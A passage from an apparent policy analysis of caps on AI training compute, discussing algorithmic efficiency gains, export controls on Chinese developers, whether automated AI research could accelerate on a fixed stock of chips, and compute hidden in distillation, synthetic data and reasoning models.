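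However, the catalogue omits the compute used for failed ideas, unpublished preliminary work and most of the later tests at larger scale. OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute outside its final runs. At the chip prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for Chinese developers, that would buy on the order of 10²⁷ FLOP, several hundred times the catalogue's total. Some of OpenAI's spending went to synthetic data and unreleased models, but the gap is too large to treat the published experiments as all the compute that the discoveries required.

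A few large runs can also use much of a research project's compute. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) examines the runs behind Moshi, a speech model. Excluding language-model runs, 42% of the runs used less than one chip-day each, and together they took a negligible share of the compute. Runs of more than five chip-years took 43% of the compute for pre-training. A tight limit on total research compute would therefore leave room for most experiments but restrict the large ones that test whether an idea works at scale.

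The compute used for innovations is rising too. Among innovations whose compute use can be measured, FLOP grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware speed grew 2.1-fold. All eight innovations dated 2024 used more compute than the GPT-2 cap would allow, and seven used more than 30 times the cap. If the trend continues, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s in 2028, and will reach the 0.2 OOM schedule's limit for a single run around 2034. But FLOP use in the catalogue also rises with the hardware available, so part of the growth may occur only because researchers use whatever hardware they have.

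The catalogue gives a text-splitting tool the same weight as the Transformer, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, on a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers brought 72% of the efficiency gain up to 2023 and the Chinchilla rule 16%. The Transformer would easily fit under the GPT-2 cap, while the Chinchilla experiments took about 10²³ FLOP, about 50 times the cap. The half of the innovations that fits under the cap could therefore account for well over half of the gains. That share depends almost entirely on one discovery in 2017, and finding the next large gain may take more compute.

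### Whether large gains show up in small tests

Inventing the Transformer took little compute, but its gains are largest in large training runs. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that the biggest innovations typically follow this pattern. Their distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent innovations is much the same as that between scale-dependent and scale-independent gains. They estimated compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) from published results, then tested five innovations in nanoGPT, a small public version of GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A CEG below 1 means the innovation wasted compute.

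| Innovation | Class | CEG from published results | CEG at 50 million parameters | CEG at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50× | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture-of-experts | Dependent | 7–11× | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention (each token looks back at only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when generating text) | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
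| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation (rescales numbers inside the network) | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention (same arithmetic, better use of chip memory) | Independent | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Last three together | Independent | Not estimated | 3.5× | 1.8× |

Sanderson and colleagues highlight the combined 3.5-fold gain as evidence that progress can continue without more compute. But that gain comes from the smaller model, and it drops to 1.8-fold in a model about twice the size. Gains that shrink this quickly don't look independent of compute. The evidence for the compute-dependent class is also weak, since its two methods became less harmful in the larger model but neither beat the baseline. The two models are close in size, and the researchers stopped training after a fixed 50,000 steps, well before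 the models had finished improving.

Henry Josephson, who worked on the study, draws a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He argues that the largest advances need a lot of compute to develop and confirm, and that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. The essay doesn't show how he calculated that figure, but it is consistent with comparing multiplied gains, which exaggerates the share from large factors. On a logarithmic scale, the published CEGs in the table give a compute-dependent share of 86% to 89%, close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues found for scale-dependent changes.

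Even so, a small test can reveal a gain that grows with compute. The 20-fold estimate for the Transformer comes from a translation model trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which matched an older design that needed 7.7 × 10¹⁹. A single H100 could do the Transformer's run in a few hours, although researchers needed large runs to get the most from the design.

Tom Davidson of Forethought makes the related objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though the world can afford fewer frontier-sized runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory can now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is small beside a GPT-4 run, but it is far more than most outsiders can afford and large enough to reveal many compute-dependent gains.

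That reply implies that useful experiments can fit under a cap on single runs. Three hundred H100s running for a month perform about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of what the 0.2 OOM schedule allows for one run in 2026. If experiments of that size are enough to find the important innovations, such a cap will rarely prevent their discovery. Josephson's argument applies more strongly to a cap on total research compute, because a laboratory needs many such experiments.

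In a podcast interview that Sanderson and colleagues quote, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described how researchers try many ideas in small models, test the promising ones at medium and then larger sizes, and combine those that still work into the final recipe. More compute helps at every stage, including the search for methods that work at any size. A cap on all compute would reduce the number of ideas researchers could try, while a cap on the final run would mostly affect the last tests.

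### Chinese developers under export controls

Export controls offer a rough real-world test of whether algorithmic research depends on compute. The United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024 (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). If research depends heavily on compute, Chinese algorithms should have fallen behind. Barnett expects the controls to have little effect, since China already has enough hardware for experiments of the size in the catalogue. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 catalogued innovations used in DeepSeek-V3, although this count may be inflated because developers tend to cite their own work.

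DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example of progress under scarcity. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performs about as well or worse. But DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the early export controls. According to Denain and Wu, the H800 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips. The controls therefore made it harder to link chips but did not limit the arithmetic in a run. The chip-hour comparison also leaves out the compute DeepSeek used for experiments, and it compares a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one.

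Total budgets show the shortage more clearly. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Denain and Wu give $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, over slightly different twelve-month periods. Even so, Chinese models have not fallen far behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Their own discoveries are only one possible reason. Chinese developers can also copy the leaders' methods and train on the outputs of leading models, and Epoch AI finds this last explanation the most convincing. Some also rent chips abroad or use smuggled ones. According to the essay, laboratories with less compute probably don't innovate faster, since Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. But richer laboratories also pay more, which confounds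 this comparison. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

A worldwide cap would remove much of this help, so the Chinese record is better evidence about catch-up progress than about how fast a capped frontier would move. The controls also seem to have changed the amount of Chinese compute more than its growth rate. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall compute gap between Chinese and American developers has stayed about the same. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a laboratory with a tenth of another's experiment compute, growing at the same rate, has algorithms that are about 4.8 times less efficient but improve just as fast. The model therefore predicts a steady lag even without copying, so the Chinese record doesn't count against it. A growth cap would lower the growth rate, and the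 controls would test the effect of that only if Chinese compute began to grow more slowly than American compute. Epoch AI thinks this could happen soon, as American companies build much larger data centres.

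## Automated research on a fixed stock of chips

In the research model of Whitfill and colleagues, efficiency gains fade once experiment compute stops growing. That model leaves out the possibility that AI systems take over the research. Better software would then let the same chips run more of these systems, or more capable ones, so research effort would rise without new hardware. The efficiency multiplier could grow faster even under a complete freeze on compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines whether this feedback loop could sustain itself.

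Forethought estimates that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. But the first systems able to do all of AI research might be slow. If a system needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Forethought's rough guess is that with full automation, software efficiency would double every month or two instead of about every six months.

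That guess assumes that training and running a model become more efficient at the same pace. The loop depends on both, because running a model with less compute lets the same chips support more automated researchers, and more efficient training raises the effective compute of a capped run.

### Doublings that speed up or slow down

Extra researchers face harder problems because the easy discoveries are made first. Forethought illustrates this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, progress slows, because two researchers need 3 months and then four researchers need 4.5 months. If those doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, progress speeds up, because the researchers need 1.5 months and then about 1.1 months.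 If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into eight months.

The returns to software research, r, separate the two cases. Here r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which includes the labour of people and AI systems. It is about 0.6 in the slowing example and 1.7 in the other. If A is software efficiency and W is cumulative research effort, then

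A ∝ W^r

On a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, so W grows at a rate proportional to A. It follows that

growth rate of A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r)

When r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth accelerates. Growth slows when r is below 1 and stays exponential when r is exactly 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table applies this rule using Forethought's illustrative starting speed, a first doubling of one month.

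| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Gain in the first year | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 13× | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35× | 46× | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1.0× | 4,100× | 10 months |
| 2 | 0.71× | No limit in the formula | 3.3 months |

Software efficiency can grow quickly in the first year even if r is below 1. With r at 0.5, it still rises 13-fold, close to the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute without a cap, but it less than doubles the following year. Whether a cap would delay AI progress by a year or two therefore depends on the initial pace of automated research, as well as on whether r is above 1.

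### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought draws mainly on Epoch AI's studies of this ratio, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds estimates for language models.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Forethought |
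| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 | Not given | Forethought |
| Logic-puzzle (satisfiability) solvers | 3.5 | Not given | Forethought |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Not given | Forethought |
| Algorithms in general | 4 | Not given | Forethought |
| Language models, earlier estimate | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
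| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |

The figure for algorithms in general is the weakest. It is the median efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by the roughly 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

Forethought's best guess for r in AI software is 1 to 4. In its judgement, this allows for up to a doubling of r because post-training and faster-running models multiply the gains from better training, and up to another doubling for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. Forethought then cuts the range to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because all the historical gains came while computing power was growing. The lower range includes values of r at which growth fades and values at which it becomes explosive.

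The uncertainty about the yearly efficiency gain makes r uncertain too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* measures research effort by the number of staff at the leading laboratories, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume threefold growth for staff and compute together.

| Yearly efficiency gain | r if research effort grows 2.4-fold a year | r if research effort grows threefold a year |
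|---|---|---|
| 1.58× | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3× | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 6× | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10× | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The conventional threefold rate puts r at or slightly above the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a pooled rate of about 2.5-fold and gets an r of 1.07. The paper also requires that AI systems take over the remaining human research tasks fast enough. Otherwise, those tasks eventually limit progress, even as software becomes more efficient. Expanding what AI can do isn't sufficient by itself either, because it spreads the same chips over more tasks without adding AI labour.

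The paper estimates how fast the remaining human work shrinks by combining METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting ratio, which also has to exceed 1, is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80%. The paper warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on input ranges chosen to span weak evidence. The result is more useful as a guide to what to measure, because knowing the efficiency rate alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined.

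Some gains depend on scale, which lowers r because a fixed stock of chips rules out the larger runs they need. The experiments on old and new recipes suggest that pre-training efficiency improves 1.5-fold to 2.2-fold a year at a fixed, large budget. With research effort growing 2.4-fold a year, that gives an r of 0.5 to 0.9. To raise r to 1, post-training would have to add a gain of 1.1-fold to 1.6-fold a year, also at fixed compute. This is well below Anthropic's informal threefold estimate, which may not hold at fixed compute.

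According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), algorithmic progress might be half as fast with constant training compute. That would halve r, and Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly block an intelligence explosion.

### More researchers, the same number of experiments

The estimates so far treat AI labour as if it could replace every other research input. But researchers also need chips for experiments, and a million AI researchers waiting for the same experiment may achieve little more than a thousand. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, puts this objection into a standard production function from economics:

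F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is human and AI labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. At σ = 0, labour and compute can be used only in fixed proportions. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). Above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute.

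To see how much σ matters, give compute and labour equal weight, start with one unit of each and multiply labour by 100:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Rise in research effort | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Discoveries get easier over time |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | Discoveries get easier over time |
| 1 | 10-fold | r above 2 |
| 2.58 | 35-fold | r above 1 |

At σ = 0.5, research effort can at most double, however many AI researchers the chips can run. Efficiency growth could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next proportional gain easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because, if that were so, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI.

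One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is based on how laboratories responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The data are 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The laboratories bought so much more compute per researcher that the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, compute would not be a hard bottleneck.

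The second version replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, calculated as research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. FLOP became cheaper, but frontier runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that AI labour adds nothing without more experiments.

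The data can't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every laboratory and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, as they point out, and the second estimate could be badly wrong. In Epoch AI's figures for the same year, most of OpenAI's research spending went to work other than final training runs, which suggests that the one-third ratio is far too low.

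Forethought's most important reply to the objection is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, a fixed stock of chips could run far more experiments of that kind. But this reply works only for questions that researchers can answer at a fixed level of capability. If useful experiments must stay near the frontier, a tenfold efficiency gain doesn't let the same chips run more of them, because it makes both small experiments and the final training run ten times as effective.

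Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small runs increases the number of useful experiments but doesn't change the condition for an intelligence explosion. To change that condition, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

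Forethought thinks they might, by choosing experiments more carefully, catching bugs before a run starts and stopping a run as soon as the result is clear. They could also concentrate on work that needs little compute, such as better prompts and software that helps models use tools. These are sensible reasons to doubt that σ is zero, but they aren't measurements, and Forethought itself cuts r partly to account for the difficulty of working around scarce chips.

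METR tested AI agents on a small case, the public contest to speed up the training of a GPT-2-sized model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and better agents might get further, so this is evidence about AI researchers in mid-2026 rather than about research on fixed hardware in general.

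Training time is a further constraint, because AI researchers can't improve themselves every few days if each new generation takes months to train. Forethought answers that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. After a 30-fold gain, for instance, they could train in a third of the time and still have ten times as much effective compute. Training time would then delay an explosion without ruling it out, provided that short runs remain useful.

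### How much room is left

The loop can't continue forever on fixed chips, whether or not it accelerates. Near the physical limit, r must fall to zero because no amount of research would improve the software further. In the long run, the height of that limit matters more for a training cap than how fast software approaches it, because a cap bounds effective compute only if the multiplier has a ceiling.

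Forethought sees no reason to expect the limit to lie just above human ability. Its main argument is that the first AI systems able to automate research will probably take orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. If software could learn as efficiently as a person, developers could in principle eliminate that whole difference. The comparison depends on uncertain estimates of the brain's computation and ignores whatever evolution built into the brain beforehand. It also shows only that such efficient learning is possible, perhaps on hardware quite different from computer chips.

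*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* provides the other published indication. It forecasts several more orders of magnitude of improvement in the GPT-2 training contest, but it extrapolates from one small model. Neither argument gives a number that a regulator could use in a cap, though both suggest room for at least a hundredfold gain. A thousandfold gain would take a little over six years at threefold a year, but could take less than a year with automated research and an r of 1.

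Some parts of the software may reach their limits much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses half of a chip's capacity, which can at most become twice as efficient. Suppose two necessary stages of training each use half the compute. If AI researchers reduce one stage's compute to almost nothing but can't improve the other, overall efficiency only about doubles. Efficiency may therefore grow in spurts that end when the parts that haven't improved use most of the compute.

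The need for scale could impose a stricter ceiling. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues set out an extreme case:

capability = min(A, C) × C

A is the quality of the algorithms and C is training compute. In this scenario, better algorithms raise capability only until A equals C. Capability then stays at C² until training runs get larger, so a cap on physical compute would limit what algorithms could achieve. If the cap let compute grow 1.58-fold a year, this ceiling would rise 2.5-fold a year, compared with 25-fold if compute grew fivefold.

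Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that this describes the real world. Researchers may have found so many methods that suit large runs because they expected larger runs. Under a lasting cap, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit the permitted size, as university groups already do. The past dominance of scale-dependent gains is therefore weaker evidence about the limit under a cap than it first appears.

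A shortage of good data could slow progress toward the limit. Some past gains came from getting better data from people, for example by paying experts to demonstrate how they solve problems. Forethought argues that this source runs out once AI systems surpass the best people, and that the systems must then construct better examples themselves, which uses some compute. New techniques would also lack the millions of human-written explanations from which today's models learn about existing methods.

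Forethought nevertheless expects these problems to lengthen an explosion by less than a factor of two. If every doubling takes 50% longer, the ratio between the lengths of successive doublings stays the same, so progress still accelerates when r is above 1. The argument is valid only if that percentage stays constant. If each step above human level makes good data harder to produce, r falls. Data quality accounted for much of the measured gain in small models, so slower progress on data could matter a great deal. But developers already train on data close to expert level in many fields, and Forethought notes that progress may not have slowed in those fields.

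### Measures of AI-led research

Anthropic has attempted the most direct measurement of how much research AI now does. It sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they take, and rated how far AI has automated each. By this measure, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes, the company published only aggregate shares, so outside researchers can't work from the task list or individual ratings.

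A share of tasks doesn't reveal how much faster research goes. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much each gain in capability adds to research effort. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

r × (rise in research effort per capability point) × (capability points per unit of ln A) > 1

They set r to 1 and the last term to 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Acceleration then requires each extra point to raise research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

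Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. In a later company survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

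A higher efficiency rate would raise r and so lower the threshold. With a tenfold yearly gain and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold would be 7%, below the reported 9%. But at 6.5 points per unit of ln A, a tenfold gain would by itself add 15 points a year, while the best models have recently gained about 14 from better recipes and larger runs combined. The 7% figure is therefore too low unless compute has contributed nothing. A threshold nearer 15% is more plausible, so the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining.

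The effect may be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic reported that the amount of code merged per engineer per day had risen about eightfold since 2024, and that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for its 2025 models. All three figures come from companies describing their own products, and lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries. The value for the newest models could also be higher than the average of 9% a point.

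In a METR pilot study from August 2025, before most of these reports, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

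## Compute spent outside the counted training run

Efficiency multipliers usually count only the compute used in the new model's training run. Developers may also have used compute to train a larger teacher model, generate synthetic training text, or produce longer answers after training. Leaving this compute out makes the new training method look more efficient than it is. A cap on the FLOP in each run also excludes most of this compute, so developers can use more in these ways than the cap would allow in the run itself.

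### Learning from a larger model

In ordinary pre-training, the text supplies one correct token at each position. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that a larger model (the teacher) gives to every possible token. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a sentence whose missing word follows "the beginning of a beautiful". BERT, a Google language model from 2018, rates "day" and "life" as likely and gives smaller probabilities to "future", "story" and "world". The student would learn nothing about these alternatives if it were given only the correct word.

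DistilBERT has 40% fewer parameters than BERT and scored 77.0 on a set of nine language tests, 97% of BERT's 79.5. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3% of BERT's, a thirty- to fortyfold reduction, but that figure is doubtful because it may compare DistilBERT with the wrong model. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT for about 90 hours on eight chips, or 720 chip-hours, and compared this only with RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT that used more compute, training on 1,024 chips for a day. DistilBERT's total is 2.9% of RoBERTa's.

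Even if training DistilBERT took 3% as much compute as training BERT, the saving disappears when the count includes BERT, its teacher. The total is then 103% of BERT's compute, for a model that reached 97% of BERT's score. DistilBERT also started with weights copied from every second layer of BERT. Starting with random weights instead lowered its average test score by 3.7 points.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for the full cost. With the usual rule of thumb for operations per parameter, it is

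C_total ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

Distillation uses compute to train the student (6 × N_S × D_S), run the teacher on the student's training text (2 × N_T × D_S), and train the teacher (6 × N_T × D_T). N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens in their training. A per-run cap on the student counts only the first term. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, running it on the student's text takes more than three times as much compute as training the student. The teacher's own training has to comply with the cap as a separate run, but it doesn't count toward the student's total.

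Busbridge and colleagues fitted their scaling law to models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beats ordinary training if a teacher already exists, up to a budget that rises with the student's size. But if the developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training with the same total compute always gives a lower error. Distillation therefore saves compute only if the teacher has other uses, such as teaching more students or serving customers.

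Teacher models often have uses besides training another developer's model. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Anthropic has said that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from Claude. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports a newer accusation involving OpenAI's leading model, but it relies on anonymous sources and no public technical evidence confirms it. If the accusations are true, American companies paid for some of the compute behind these Chinese models.

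DeepSeek-V3's low chip-hour count also leaves out compute that DeepSeek spent on earlier training runs. V3 learned partly from a version of the company's reasoning model R1 that was built on an older model, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. Some of V3's apparent advantage over Llama 3.1 405B therefore came from those earlier runs.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning for about 160 hours on 32 chips, or about 5,120 chip-hours. Transferring what that model had learned to a 7-billion-parameter model took another 32 chip-hours. Training the larger model directly took about 320 hours. If that run also used 32 chips, the transfer alone took about 1/320 as many chip-hours, but the transfer and the small model's training together took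 about half as many.

Under a worldwide cap, a new teacher must also fit within the limit, so each teacher can add at most one permitted run of hidden training compute, but several teachers could add more. Sanh and colleagues describe learning from a group of models as a standard form of distillation, and a developer could train ten specialists, each up to the limit, and use them to teach one generalist. The generalist's run would comply with the cap, although eleven runs' worth of training compute went into the model. The model would probably still be worse than one trained in a single run eleven times as large, because Busbridge and colleagues found that training a teacher for one student wastes compute.

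### Text that models write

Developers also use teacher models to compose exercises, solve problems and rephrase documents, then train student models on this synthetic data. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter of the teacher. This is inference, the use of a finished model, so it doesn't count toward a training cap. Training the student on a synthetic token adds the same amount to its counted compute as training it on a token of web text, even if the student learns more from the synthetic one.

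Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters generates 4 trillion tokens, which takes 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer keeps the better half of the tokens and trains a model with 20 billion parameters on them, which takes 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating the data, which is not counted, takes nearly seven times as much compute as the counted training run. Filtering existing web text also raises the value of each token, but a small classifier can usually do this with far less compute.

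Synthetic text seems to be common in recent training. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment on algorithmic progress, lists rephrasing text with language models among recent innovations and says it works better than training repeatedly on the same text. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used other developers' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Figures for the compute used to generate synthetic text are harder to find. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 research compute, for example, groups synthetic data with experiments.

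### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks uses compute in two steps. The model first writes many attempts at each problem, and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to write and another six to train on. If developers train on every attempt, writing accounts for a quarter of the compute. If they train on only one in four, it accounts for more than half. A per-run cap that covers post-training should count both steps, but a cap that counts only the parameter updates would miss the writing.

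Early reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on. In the August 2025 essay that discusses DeepSeek-V3, Ho and Berg estimate how much extra pre-training compute would have produced the same improvement. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and test scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Estimates from other tests and model pairs ranged from no gain to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about tenfold.

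The estimate depends on guesses about which model each reasoning model was built from. It also ignores other improvements in pre-training, which Epoch AI thinks could make the estimated gain too low. The gain also varied by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning helped little with writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken.

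Part of the tenfold gain came from longer answers. Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and found that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, which works out to a little over threefold each. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. The gain from reasoning training is mostly a real saving in training compute, but the gain from longer thinking comes from compute that developers spend each time someone uses the model.

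### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI used new reasoning methods to make progress without a larger final run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates this with round numbers. A run like GPT-4.5's might cost $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. With reasoning methods and the same post-training budget, $20 million of pre-training would give the same performance, so the whole run would cost about a ninth as much. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, GPT-5 outscored GPT-4.5 by about as much as the best models gain in a year.

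OpenAI could have applied the same post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, this would have taken more experiments, more training problems and more time than was practical while competitors were catching up. Total compute probably rose even as the final run shrank, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A larger model may also have generated some of the training data. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI distilled o3, an earlier reasoning model, partly from GPT-4.5.

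The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best-performing models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Threefold growth over that period is 1.55-fold a year, almost exactly what a cap of 0.2 OOM a year would allow. Capabilities still improved at their usual pace. This rough natural test suggests that a cap on final runs might slow progress very little for a few years, at least while developers can expand their research compute and have a new method to exploit.

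But the room to scale up the new method runs out quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers have been increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in the example becomes $20 million after four months and $200 million after eight. By then, reinforcement learning makes up most of the run, and a cap that includes post-training limits it directly. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 because reinforcement learning was scaling up so quickly.

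### Longer thinking after training

A cap on training compute doesn't limit how much compute a finished model uses at inference. Caputo (2025) finds the same gap in existing law in a working draft, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Caputo argues that this threshold may miss the gains of reasoning models unless regulators stretch the Act's phrase "cumulative compute" quite far.

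Longer thinking takes less compute than a larger training run if the developer needs few enough answers. For example, a model might have 100 billion parameters and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Using the figure derived from Ho and Berg, a threefold gain from a larger run would take another 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If longer thinking brings the same gain by lengthening each answer from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, it takes an extra 3.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer. The two methods use the same amount of extra compute at about six billion answers. A popular chatbot could pass that number quickly, but a laboratory that puts a million hard questions to its model would use less than a thousandth of the extra compute needed for the larger run.

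Longer thinking at inference can only partly substitute for training compute, since some tasks barely benefit from it. But developers can also use inference compute after one permitted run to improve the next, by generating long answers and training the next model on the best of them. DeepSeek used a version of R1 in this way to train DeepSeek-V3.

### A ledger for one model

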